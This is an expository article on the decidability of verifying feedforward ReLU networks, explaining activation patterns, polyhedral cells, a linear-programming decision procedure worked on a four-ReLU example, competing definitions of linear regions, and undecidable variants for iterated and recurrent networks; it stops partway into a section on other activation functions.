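# Activation Patterns and the Decidability of ReLU Network Verification

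## ReLU networks, verification queries and what "decidable" means

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that studies how to prove what a trained neural network can and cannot output. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numerical constants, which a training procedure adjusts until the function does well on a finite set of examples. People then use it on inputs outside that set. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) motivate *Reluplex* by noting that networks can react wrongly to slight changes in an input, and that large networks are far too complicated to check by hand. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a requirement, for example that no image close to a given photograph of a dog receives the label "cat". It tries either to prove that the requirement holds for every input it covers or to find an input that breaks it.

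Much of the theory concerns networks whose only non-linear part is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. This function, max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, both linear. If the case of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network becomes an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A question about infinitely many inputs then becomes a finite list of questions about linear inequalities.

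### The network

A feedforward ReLU network takes d numbers as input and sends them through L hidden layers in order, with no loops. Each neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies the ReLU and hands max(0, z) to the next layer. If a⁽⁰⁾ = x is the input vector, W⁽ᵏ⁾ the matrix of weights in layer k and b⁽ᵏ⁾ the vector of biases, then for k = 1, …, L

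z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, a⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer takes one more weighted sum, y = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ a⁽ᴸ⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾, and applies no ReLU. The letter m stands for the width of a layer (its number of neurons) and n for the total number of ReLUs in the network.

Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that this form also covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because they correspond to layers in which many weights are zero and certain neurons share the rest.

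All weights and biases are rational numbers. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) justifies this restriction by noting that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs its input as a finite text. A fraction can be written as a finite text using its numerator and denominator, but most real numbers have no finite text. In practice, the restriction excludes no stored network whose weights and biases are finite floating-point numbers, because every such number is a fraction. The inputs x, however, range over all real numbers.

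### The query

A requirement on a network usually has the form "for every input that satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls P the precondition and Q the postcondition. Verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output does not satisfy Q.

A query expresses that search as a network N, a finite list of linear inequalities on the inputs x, and another on the outputs y = N(x), all with rational coefficients. The question is whether some x satisfies every inequality on both lists. If one exists, the answer is sat, short for satisfiable, and that x is a counterexample to the requirement. If none exists, the answer is unsat, which is the desired answer because it means the requirement holds for every input in its scope.

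Albarghouthi uses the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, and its output is a score for each of the ten digits. Suppose it correctly classifies an image c as a 7. It must still do so as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1. The precondition |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ 0.1 amounts to two linear inequalities per pixel, 1,568 in all. The requirement fails if some other digit scores at least as high as the 7. That condition is an "or" over nine digits, which a list of inequalities that must all hold cannot express. The verifier therefore runs nine queries, one per wrong digit, each with a single output constraint such as y₁ ≥ y₇. The requirement holds if all nine queries are unsat and fails if any is sat.

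Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, write the same question as "∃x ∈ Init: N(x) ∈ Acc", where Init is the region of allowed inputs and Acc the region of wrong outputs. Queries about real systems also take this form, including those Katz and colleagues posed about a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

In practice, users write queries in a text format called VNN-LIB. A line such as (<= Y0 Y1) constrains the outputs, and the network is stored in a separate file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic while verifiers often treat them as functions on the real numbers, and that version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which they meant. Version 2.0 adds explicit number types. The decidability question concerns the real-number interpretation. With 32-bit numbers, 784 pixels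 have at most 2²⁵⁰⁸⁸ possible combinations of values, so an algorithm could in principle try them all, although that is far too many for any computer. An algorithm can't do this with real inputs, which have infinitely many possible values.

### What "decidable" means

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the right answer on every instance. For verification, the instances are queries and the answers are sat and unsat. The definition sets no limit on running time, which varies widely even among working tools. In the results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one tool took more than twenty times as long as another on the same unsat instance.

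It is not obvious that such an algorithm exists. Testing a function on a few inputs can give the wrong idea of what it computes, as a small network from Bollig shows. The network has two inputs and three ReLUs, and its outputs at (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) are 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. Someone who tested only these points would probably guess that the network approximates the larger of its two inputs. At (−1, −1), where the larger input is −1, the network outputs 0.07, because none of the three pre-activations is positive, all three ReLUs output zero, and only the output bias remains. The output at (−10, −10) is also 0.07.

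More tests would have caught that error, but no finite number of tests suffices in general. Suppose a network with one input x has passed a test at each of finitely many points. Choose a rational number c between two of them and a rational ε > 0 smaller than the distance from c to the nearest tested point. The function

( ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε) ) / ε

equals 1 at c and 0 at every point at least ε away from c. Adding a large multiple of it to the network's output takes three more ReLUs, or three per layer if the network is deep. The enlarged network agrees with the old one at every tested point and has a spike of any chosen height between them. Test results alone therefore cannot tell a safe network from an unsafe one, and a verifier has to use the weights.

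One way to answer a query is to compute a bound on how steeply the output can rise, then test on a grid fine enough to rule out violations between neighbouring points. This works for some queries over a bounded region. But the number of grid points multiplies with each input dimension, and ten values per pixel give 10⁷⁸⁴ possible images for a 784-pixel input. If a violation occurs only at a single point that lies on none of the grids, refining the grid will never find it.

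Another idea is to list all rational inputs, evaluate the network exactly on each, and stop at the first counterexample. This procedure can only answer sat. On an unsat query it runs forever, and an observer can never tell whether the next input will end the search. We would also need to prove that it stops on every sat query, because the only violating inputs might be irrational and so never appear on the list. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, raise a closely related objection to an earlier proof that began by guessing a violating input. They point out that an algorithm cannot guess real numbers without a bound on their length.

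Some closely related problems are undecidable. Bournez and colleagues show that a ReLU network only four neurons wide can simulate any Turing machine if its output is repeatedly fed back in as its next input. The construction stores the machine's memory in the digits of a real number, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves a gap between numbers with different leading digits, so a continuous function can extract the leading digit. An algorithm that could decide whether some starting point ever reaches a given region would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The undecidability comes from the unlimited number of rounds, whereas a query as defined above applies the network once, through a fixed number of layers.

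What is known about decidability also depends on the activation function. Bollig proves that queries about feedforward ReLU networks are decidable. If the networks may also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, together with a logarithmic variant of the ReLU, Bollig shows that deciding general logical statements about them is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's problem about real arithmetic with the exponential function, and lists that problem's status as unknown. A network with no activation functions is a single affine map, so a query about it is a system of linear inequalities.

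### The one fact borrowed from optimisation

Such systems are the subject of linear programming. A linear program, or LP, asks for a point that satisfies a finite set of linear inequalities, possibly one that also makes some linear function as large or as small as possible. The decidability argument takes one fact from this field without proof:

*Whether a finite system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has a solution in the real numbers can be decided in polynomial time. If the system has a solution, it has a rational one of polynomial size.*

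"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's written length. "Polynomial size" means that the number of digits in the solution's numerators and denominators has the same kind of limit.

A solvable system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients always has a rational solution. We can find one by turning a suitable selection of the inequalities into equations, setting any variable that remains free to zero, and solving. Solving linear equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and applying these to fractions always gives fractions. Cramer's rule expresses the solution through determinants of the coefficients, which limits how many digits it can have. The claim can fail when variables are multiplied together. For example, the equation x² = 2 has whole-number coefficients, but both its solutions are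 irrational.

The best-known algorithm for deciding whether a set of linear constraints has a solution is the simplex method, on which Katz and colleagues based their verifier. It repeatedly exchanges variables in a table of equations until every variable lies within its bounds or some variable provably cannot. With a suitable rule for choosing the exchanges, it always stops. It is fast on most practical problems, but with the usual rules it can take exponentially many steps on specially built ones. The ellipsoid and interior-point methods are guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

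Strict inequalities need one extra variable, t ≤ 1. We replace each condition of the form "left side < right side" with "left side + t ≤ right side", using the same t throughout, and maximize t. The strict system has a solution exactly when t can be positive.

### A network with four ReLUs

The example from here on is a small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers of two neurons each, so d = 2, L = 2, m = 2 and n = 4.

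| Layer | Pre-activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 1 | z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 | a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2) |
| Hidden layer 2 | z3 = a1 + a2 − 1 and z4 = a1 + a2 + 1 | a3 = max(0, z3) and a4 = max(0, z4) |
| Output layer | none | y = a4 − 2·a3 − 1 |

When x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 0.5, the first layer has z1 = 0.75 and z2 = −0.25, so a1 = 0.75 and a2 = 0. The second layer has z3 = 0.75 + 0 − 1 = −0.25 and z4 = 0.75 + 0 + 1 = 1.75, so a3 = 0 and a4 = 1.75. The output is y = 1.75 − 0 − 1 = 0.75.

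At x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, all four pre-activations are positive: z1 = 1.5, z2 = 0.5, z3 = 1 and z4 = 3. The ReLUs therefore leave them unchanged, and the output is y = 3 − 2 − 1 = 0.

Two queries go with this network. Both have the input constraints −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and each adds one constraint on the output:

- **y ≥ 0.9.** A counterexample would refute the requirement that the output always stays below 0.9. This query will prove sat.
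- **y ≤ −0.1.** A counterexample would refute the requirement that the output always stays above −0.1. This query will prove unsat.

Spot checks settle neither query. The output is 0 at the centre of the square and at all four corners, so those five points alone could suggest that the network is constant. The output of 0.75 at (0.25, 0.5) shows that it isn't, but this value satisfies neither y ≥ 0.9 nor y ≤ −0.1.

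## Activation patterns: how fixing every ReLU makes the network affine

Testing single points did not settle either query about the four-ReLU network. A verifier can do better by treating a whole region of inputs at once, because the network is affine wherever every ReLU stays in one phase. A ReLU is in its active phase when its input z ≥ 0 and it outputs z, and in its inactive phase when z ≤ 0 and it outputs 0. An activation pattern assigns one phase to every ReLU in the network. For a network with n ReLUs, we write the pattern as a string of n digits, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

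In the example, the digits follow the order z1, z2, z3, z4. The earlier input (0.25, 0.5) makes only z1 and z4 positive, so its pattern is 1001. The other earlier input, (1, 0.5), has the pattern 1111.

*Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on how a verifier should choose which ReLU to examine next, states the central fact that fixing the activation pattern reduces the network to a single affine transformation. The derivation takes only substitution and also shows which inputs the transformation is valid for. A verifier needs both the transformation and that set of inputs.

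### From a pattern to an affine map

Choose any pattern. For each hidden layer k, let D⁽ᵏ⁾ be the square matrix with that layer's digits on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a vector by D⁽ᵏ⁾ keeps the entries of the active neurons and replaces the others with zero. The ReLUs do the same thing to any input on which their phases match the pattern. On such inputs, layer k therefore computes

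a⁽ᵏ⁾ = D⁽ᵏ⁾ (W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾).

The maximum has disappeared, and what remains is an affine map. Suppose that the previous layer's output is already an affine function of the network's input, a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾x + c⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. This is true at the start, where a⁽⁰⁾ = x. Substituting gives

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ x + (W⁽ᵏ⁾c⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾), a⁽ᵏ⁾ = D⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁾,

so the pre-activations and outputs of layer k are affine in x as well. After L layers and the final weighted sum, the output is y = Ax + c with

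A = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾,

and c collects the biases, each multiplied by the matrices of the layers after it. Every entry of A and c is a sum of products of weights, biases, zeros and ones, so it is rational if the network's constants are.

For pattern 1101 in the example, both ReLUs of the first layer are active, so D⁽¹⁾ is the identity matrix and a1 + a2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The second layer then has z3 = 2·x1 − 1 and z4 = 2·x1 + 1. The pattern's digits for this layer are 01, so D⁽²⁾ replaces z3 with zero and keeps z4. The output is y = (2·x1 + 1) − 0 − 1 = 2·x1. Pattern 1111 differs only in keeping z3, which gives y = (2·x1 + 1) − 2·(2·x1 − 1) − 1 = 2 − 2·x1.

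### From a pattern to a cell

The formula for a pattern gives a number at every input, including inputs where the ReLUs are in other phases. At the origin, the formula for 1111 gives 2, but the network's output there is 0. We therefore need to describe the inputs on which the formula holds.

An activation pattern requires z ≥ 0 for each ReLU whose digit is 1 and z ≤ 0 for each ReLU whose digit is 0, where z is the ReLU's pre-activation. With the pattern fixed, each z is an affine function of the input x, so each condition is a linear inequality on x. The inputs that satisfy all n inequalities form the pattern's cell. The cell is a polyhedron, possibly empty. It is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

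The inequality for a neuron depends on the digits of all earlier layers. In the example, z3 is 2·x1 − 1 if the first two digits are 11, x1 + x2 − 1 if they are 10, x1 − x2 − 1 if they are 01, and −1 if they are 00. Unless those two digits are fixed, the condition z3 ≥ 0 cannot be written as a system of linear inequalities in x1 and x2. The inputs (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) both give z3 = 0.2, but their midpoint (0.2, 0) gives z3 = −0.6. The set of inputs that make this neuron active is therefore not convex, whereas every cell is convex.

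In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) turn this construction into an algorithm that takes a pattern and returns one half-space for each neuron. They find that many of the half-spaces are duplicates or follow from the others. Cell 1101 is a small example. Its four inequalities are x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, 2·x1 − 1 ≤ 0 and 2·x1 + 1 ≥ 0. Adding the first two gives x1 ≥ 0, which implies the fourth.

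Sometimes all the coefficients of x are zero and the inequality contains only a constant. Vincent and Schwager treat this as a degenerate constraint, which is satisfied by either every input or none. Pattern 0011 has such a constraint. With both first-layer ReLUs inactive, z3 equals −1, but the third digit requires z3 ≥ 0, so the cell is empty.

### The seven cells of the example

Seven of the 16 patterns have a non-empty cell. The table leaves out inequalities that follow from the others, and also the limits −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, which are part of the queries, not the network.

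| Pattern | Cell | Output y on the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≥ 0.5 | 2 − 2·x1 |
| 1101 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ 0.5 | 2·x1 |
| 1011 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 − x1 − x2 |
| 1001 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 |
| 0111 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 2 − x1 + x2 |
| 0101 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − x2 |
| 0001 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |

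The other nine cells are empty. Eight of them belong to the patterns that end in 0. These patterns require z4 ≤ 0, but z4 is always at least 1 because a1 and a2 are never negative. The ninth belongs to the pattern 0011. A later section covers how many of the 2ⁿ patterns can have a non-empty cell in general.

Along each border between cells, some pre-activation is zero. For the first layer, these borders are the two diagonals of the square, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0. The border where z3 = 0 bends twice. It follows the line x1 + x2 = 1 down to (0.5, 0.5), runs vertically along x1 = 0.5 to (0.5, −0.5), and continues along x1 − x2 = 1. Each corner lies on a diagonal because z3 has a different formula on each side of that diagonal.

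Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe this behaviour for networks of any depth. Within each region defined by the earlier layers, a neuron's border lies on a single hyperplane. The border may bend where it meets a border from an earlier layer, and it can consist of separate pieces. In their one-input example, a neuron in the second layer has the pre-activation 4·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, 1 − x) − 3. This is positive below x = −0.5, negative between −0.5 and 0.5, and positive above 0.5, so the neuron switches off and then on again as x increases.

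### Why the cells cover every input

The cells are useful to a verifier only if no input escapes them. This follows from a slightly stronger statement:

*An input x lies in the cell of a pattern exactly when every digit of the pattern matches a phase that its ReLU has at x.*

Suppose first that x lies in the cell. The pre-activations of the first hidden layer do not depend on any phase, so their formulas give the true values. Where the digit is 1, the cell's inequality gives z ≥ 0, so max(0, z) = z. Where the digit is 0, it gives z ≤ 0, so max(0, z) = 0. In both cases, D⁽¹⁾ produces the ReLU's true output. The next layer then receives true inputs, so its formulas give true pre-activations, and the argument repeats up to layer L. Every digit therefore matches a true phase of its ReLU, and Ax + c equals the network's true output.

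Conversely, suppose every digit matches a phase of its ReLU at x. By the same layer-by-layer argument, the formulas give the true pre-activations. These have the signs the cell requires, so x satisfies all n inequalities.

The cells cover the input space. If we run the network on any input x and write 1 for each ReLU with z > 0 and 0 for each of the others, then x lies in the cell of the resulting pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses the same induction for a slightly different kind of region, in which an active neuron must have z > 0.

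### What happens at z = 0

When z = 0, both phases hold and both give the output 0. An input at which exactly j pre-activations are zero lies in 2ʲ cells, because each of those j digits may be 0 or 1. At the origin of the example, z1 and z2 are zero while z3 = −1 and z4 = 1, so the origin belongs to the four cells 1101, 1001, 0101 and 0001. Their formulas all give y = 0 there. The formulas of overlapping cells always agree where the cells overlap, because each formula equals the network's output at every input in its cell.

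Allowing the overlaps keeps every inequality non-strict, the form linear programs take directly. Vincent and Schwager replace the strict inequality with a non-strict one for this reason, noting that the ReLU outputs zero on the boundary whichever phase we assign to it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same choice and points out that it makes every region a closed polyhedron.

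Overlaps can be much larger than a shared edge or corner, as a small change to the example shows. If we lower the bias of z4 from 1 to 0, so that z4 = a1 + a2, and raise the output bias from −1 to 0, so that y = a4 − 2·a3, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same function. But wherever z1 and z2 are both negative, a1 and a2 are zero, so z4 is now exactly zero throughout the quarter of the plane to the left of both diagonals.

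In the altered network, the patterns 0001 and 0000 have the same cell, which is that whole quarter. Both formulas give y = 0 there, so the overlap is harmless. Three more patterns now have non-empty cells with no area. The cells of 1000 and 0100 are rays, and the cell of 1100 is just the origin. The altered network has 11 non-empty cells, compared with seven in the original. A verifier that checks all 11 does some unnecessary work but still reaches the right answer.

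Two cells of the altered network coincide completely, so their interiors overlap. Huchette and colleagues write that the interiors of all full-dimensional linear regions are disjoint, where "full-dimensional" means that a region has room in every direction, unlike a line or a point. For closed cells, this requires the further assumption that no pre-activation is zero throughout a full-dimensional region. Vincent and Schwager likewise want their polyhedra to overlap only in sets of zero volume. The altered network meets neither condition, but its cells together still cover every input, which is the condition that matters for verification.

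Making both inequalities strict would remove the overlaps but can leave part of the input space outside every region, which is a worse problem. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define regions this way, with every pre-activation either above or below zero. In the altered network, no input in the left quarter belongs to any such region. Adding boundaries to the regions afterwards does not recover the interior of that quarter, so a verifier that searched only these regions and their boundaries would miss any counterexample there. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) describes this possibility as a measure-zero phenomenon, meaning that a network with randomly chosen real weights and biases has probability zero of showing it. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022)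 likewise builds its theory on conditions that hold for all but a measure-zero set of networks.

That restriction is reasonable in geometry, but a decision procedure must be correct on every network. Networks with rational constants form a countable set, which has measure zero, so a theorem about almost all networks need not hold for any of them. The degenerate case is also easy to produce, since a neuron with zero bias has a pre-activation of zero wherever all the neurons that feed it are inactive. With closed cells, such a neuron needs no special treatment.

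### Cells and linear regions

Much of the literature speaks of a network's "linear regions", meaning the pieces of input space on which it is affine. It is tempting to equate these with the cells. Stargalla and colleagues found six inequivalent definitions in use and sorted 22 papers by the ones they follow. Two of the definitions depend on the pattern, and the other four depend only on the function that the network computes. If R₁ to R₆ are the numbers of regions that one network has under the six definitions, in the order of the table below, then

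R₆ ≤ R₅ ≤ R₄ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₁.

Four networks show where the counts differ. The first is the running example in its original form. The second, network P, comes from Stargalla and colleagues, has six ReLUs and computes max(−x2, min(0, −x1)). The third, network Q, has three ReLUs and computes a function from the same paper, max(0, x1) + max(0, −x2) − max(0, x1 − x2). The fourth is the three-ReLU spike from the previous section, which is zero except on a short interval.

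| Definition | What counts as one region | Example | P | Q | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region (R₁) | All inputs with the same pattern, counting z = 0 as inactive | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Proper activation region (R₂) | An activation region that is full-dimensional | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Convex region (R₃) | One polyhedron in a division of the input space into as few affine pieces as possible, all convex and fitting face to face | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
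| Open connected region (R₄) | A largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Closed connected region (R₅) | A largest possible closed, connected, full-dimensional set on which the function is affine | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Affine region (R₆) | All inputs that share one affine formula, connected or not, if they form a full-dimensional set | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

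The running example has seven activation regions, and its seven affine formulas are all different, so R₁ = R₆ = 7. The numbers between them must also be 7 by the inequalities.

In network P, two of the seven activation regions are the halves of the horizontal axis, which have no area, so five regions with area remain. The output is −x2 on three of these: the two lower quadrants and the wedge on the right between the horizontal axis and the upward diagonal. Combining the wedge with the lower right quadrant gives a convex piece and reduces the count to four. Combining the two quadrants instead would give a half-plane, which is also convex, but the upper left quadrant would border only half of the half-plane's edge, so the pieces would not fit face to face. Combining all three regions reduces the count to three, but the resulting region is connected and not convex.

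Network Q outputs zero on the upper left and lower right quadrants, which touch only at the origin. An open set cannot connect them through a single point, but a closed set can, so R₄ counts two zero regions and R₅ counts one. The spike is zero on both sides of its interval, but these sides do not touch, so only the last definition combines them into one region.

Confusing the definitions has led to mistakes in published work. Stargalla and colleagues discuss Wang's algorithm, which was meant to find closed connected regions by merging activation regions. They show that a closed connected region need not be a union of closures of activation regions, because it can extend along a line through the middle of another region. With a small correction, the algorithm counts open connected regions instead. Huchette and colleagues define a linear region by its set of active units but later disregard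 regions without full dimension, switching from the first definition to the second.

Hanin and Rolnick give two main reasons why neighbouring activation regions can share an affine formula. The first is that every ReLU in some layer is inactive, so the output no longer depends on x or on which neurons are active in earlier layers. The second is a coincidence among the weights, which has probability zero if the weights are random. They prove that, for almost all networks, two different patterns give different gradients if each leaves at least one neuron active in every layer. The numbers of activation regions and linear regions are therefore usually similar, although this is not guaranteed for a particular network.

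Verifiers use cells rather than linear regions because the inequalities that define a cell can serve directly as the constraints of a linear program. A linear region may be non-convex, like the region of network P where the output is −x2, and no single system of linear inequalities can describe a non-convex region. However, a verifier that uses cells may examine several on which the network computes the same formula.

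### Different patterns for the same function

The original and altered networks agree on every input but can have different activation patterns, so a function does not determine its patterns. At (−0.5, 0), the original network has z4 = 1, so only the pattern 0001 fits. The altered network has z4 = 0 there, so 0000 fits as well.

A network with one input and two ReLUs shows how far this freedom goes. For any number c, it can compute

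y = max(0, x − c) − max(0, c − x) + c.

This equals x everywhere, because the first term contributes x − c above c and the second contributes the same quantity below c. The function therefore has one linear region for every choice of c, but the network has one full-dimensional cell on each side of c. Changing c can move the border between the cells anywhere on the line without changing any output. For example, the input x = 1 has the pattern 10 when c = 0 and the pattern 01 when c = 5.

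The output's slope stays the same across the border because the slopes of the two terms change by opposite amounts at c. For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for such cancellations. It groups the neurons whose pre-activations vanish on the same hyperplane and checks whether their changes of slope sum to zero.

Activation patterns describe how a particular network computes its function, so two networks that compute the same function can give a verifier very different sets of cases. ReluSplitter, a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, uses this to make networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

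## The decidability argument, premise by premise

Because the cells cover every input and each has its own affine formula, the following procedure answers any query:

1. List all 2ⁿ activation patterns.
2. For each pattern, compute the formula Ax + c and the n inequalities that define the cell.
3. Form a linear program from the query's input constraints, the cell's inequalities and the query's output constraints, with Ax + c in place of the output y.
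4. Answer sat if at least one of these programs has a solution, and unsat if none has.

Katz and colleagues use this procedure to prove that Reluplex can always reach an answer. In the proof, the verifier splits on every ReLU until each has a definite phase, then runs the simplex method on every resulting problem. The procedure proves that an algorithm exists, but they observe that enumerating the cases is practical only for very small networks. Each network in their case study has 300 ReLUs and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

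The running example has four ReLUs, so each query needs 16 linear programs. For the query y ≥ 0.9, six of them have solutions. A solution to the program for pattern 1101, for instance, is a point of the square with x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ 0.5 and 2·x1 ≥ 0.9. The point (0.5, 0) is one. The network outputs 1 there, so the answer is sat.

For the query y ≤ −0.1, nine programs have no solution because their cells are empty. The other seven are infeasible for the reasons in the table, so the answer is unsat.

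| Pattern | What y ≤ −0.1 requires on the cell | Why no input meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | x1 ≥ 1.05 | The query allows only x1 ≤ 1 |
| 1101 | x1 ≤ −0.05 | The cell's inequalities imply x1 ≥ 0 |
| 1011 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.1 | The query allows only x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 |
| 1001 | x1 + x2 ≤ −0.1 | The cell requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0 |
| 0111 | x1 − x2 ≥ 2.1 | The query allows only x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1 |
| 0101 | x1 − x2 ≤ −0.1 | The cell requires x1 − x2 ≥ 0 |
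| 0001 | 0 ≤ −0.1 | The inequality is false for every input |

### Why the procedure is correct

The procedure always stops. There are 2ⁿ patterns, computing each formula takes finitely many additions and multiplications of fractions, and an algorithm can decide each linear program in finite time.

If the procedure answers sat, then the linear program of some pattern has a solution x. Since x satisfies the cell's inequalities, the network's true output at x is Ax + c. The program also requires x to satisfy the input constraints and Ax + c to satisfy the output constraints, so x is a real counterexample.

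Suppose a counterexample x exists. Because the cells cover the input space, x lies in the cell of some pattern, and that pattern's formula gives the network's true output at x. So x satisfies that pattern's linear program, and the procedure returns sat. An unsat result therefore means there is no counterexample.

The sat direction needs the cell inequalities. Without them, the query y ≥ 1.5 would wrongly come out sat, because the formula for pattern 1111 gives 2 at the origin, which lies outside that pattern's cell. The unsat direction needs the full list of patterns.

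### Conditions with "or" and strict inequalities

An output condition may be an "or" of several alternatives, such as the nine wrong digits in the classifier example. The procedure then solves one linear program for each pair of pattern and alternative, at most 9·2ⁿ in that example. Any finite combination of "and" and "or" works the same way, because we can rewrite it as a finite list of alternatives, each a list of inequalities.

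The argument also covers questions that do not look like queries at first. Bollig considers whether a network with two inputs and two outputs is injective, meaning that different inputs never give the same output. A violation consists of two inputs x and x′ with equal outputs and either x1 ≠ x1′ or x2 ≠ x2′. If the network has n ReLUs, two copies placed side by side have 2n ReLUs and 2²ⁿ patterns. Each "≠" means "less than or greater than", so there are four alternatives, and solving 4·2²ⁿ linear programs decides whether the network is injective.

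The inequalities in that example are strict. A requirement of the form "the output is at most 1" also leads to a strict inequality, because violating it means y > 1. With the extra variable t introduced earlier, this becomes y ≥ 1 + t, and a pattern contains a violation only if the largest possible t is positive. On cell 1101 of the running example, y = 2·x1 and x1 ≤ 0.5, so y is at most 1 and the largest possible t is 0. No other cell gives a positive t, so the query y > 1 is unsat. The query y ≥ 1 is sat, because the output at (0.5, 0) is exactly 1.

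The cell inequalities need no such variable, because both phases of a ReLU include z = 0. Sälzer and Lange (2021) use closed phases this way in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

In the 2022 journal version, Sälzer and Lange extend the proof to every piecewise-linear activation function, with pieces that include their left endpoint but not their right one. They therefore add a variable for each unit and check that it is strictly negative. This is necessary for functions with jumps. For example, a step function that outputs 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards would have two possible outputs at zero if both pieces were closed. For a continuous function, neighbouring pieces agree where they meet, so closed pieces are enough.

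### Without a limit on the number of ReLUs

The proof has five premises: the computation uses finitely many ReLUs, every unit is piecewise linear, the weights are rational, the constraints are linear, and the arithmetic is exact. Removing any of them breaks the proof as it stands, but only some of the removals make the problem undecidable.

The first premise fails when a system keeps feeding a network's output back in as its next input. For a fixed number of rounds T, we can chain T copies of the network into a single deep network with nT ReLUs and 2ⁿᵀ patterns, so the procedure still works. But if we ask whether a violation ever occurs, with no limit on the number of rounds, the list of patterns is infinite.

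Bournez and colleagues proved this question undecidable for networks only four neurons wide. In their theorem, the network maps the cube [0, 1]⁴ to itself, and its number of layers may grow with the Turing machine it simulates. Rational linear inequalities define a starting region and a target region. The question is whether some point of the starting region ever reaches the target region, and it remains undecidable even if both regions are boxes.

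The starting region in their proof is a single point, which encodes a Turing machine about to run on an empty tape. The undecidability therefore does not depend on having infinitely many possible inputs.

Bollig proves a related result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector of numbers after each item. It is undecidable whether some finite string of letters makes such a network's final output at least ½. The proof uses a network that simulates a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. Each state has one ReLU, which holds the probability that the automaton is in that state. It was already known to be undecidable whether some string takes such an automaton to a final state with at least a given probability.

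The sigmoid output unit in Bollig's network only performs a comparison, since its output is at least ½ exactly when its input is at least 0, so it is not the cause. There are finitely many strings of each length, and a computer can test each one exactly. A search through longer and longer strings would therefore find a violation if one existed, but would never end if there were none.

### Without piecewise-linear units

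The proof also works for other activation functions with a finite number of linear pieces, because n units with k pieces each have at most kⁿ patterns. One example is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

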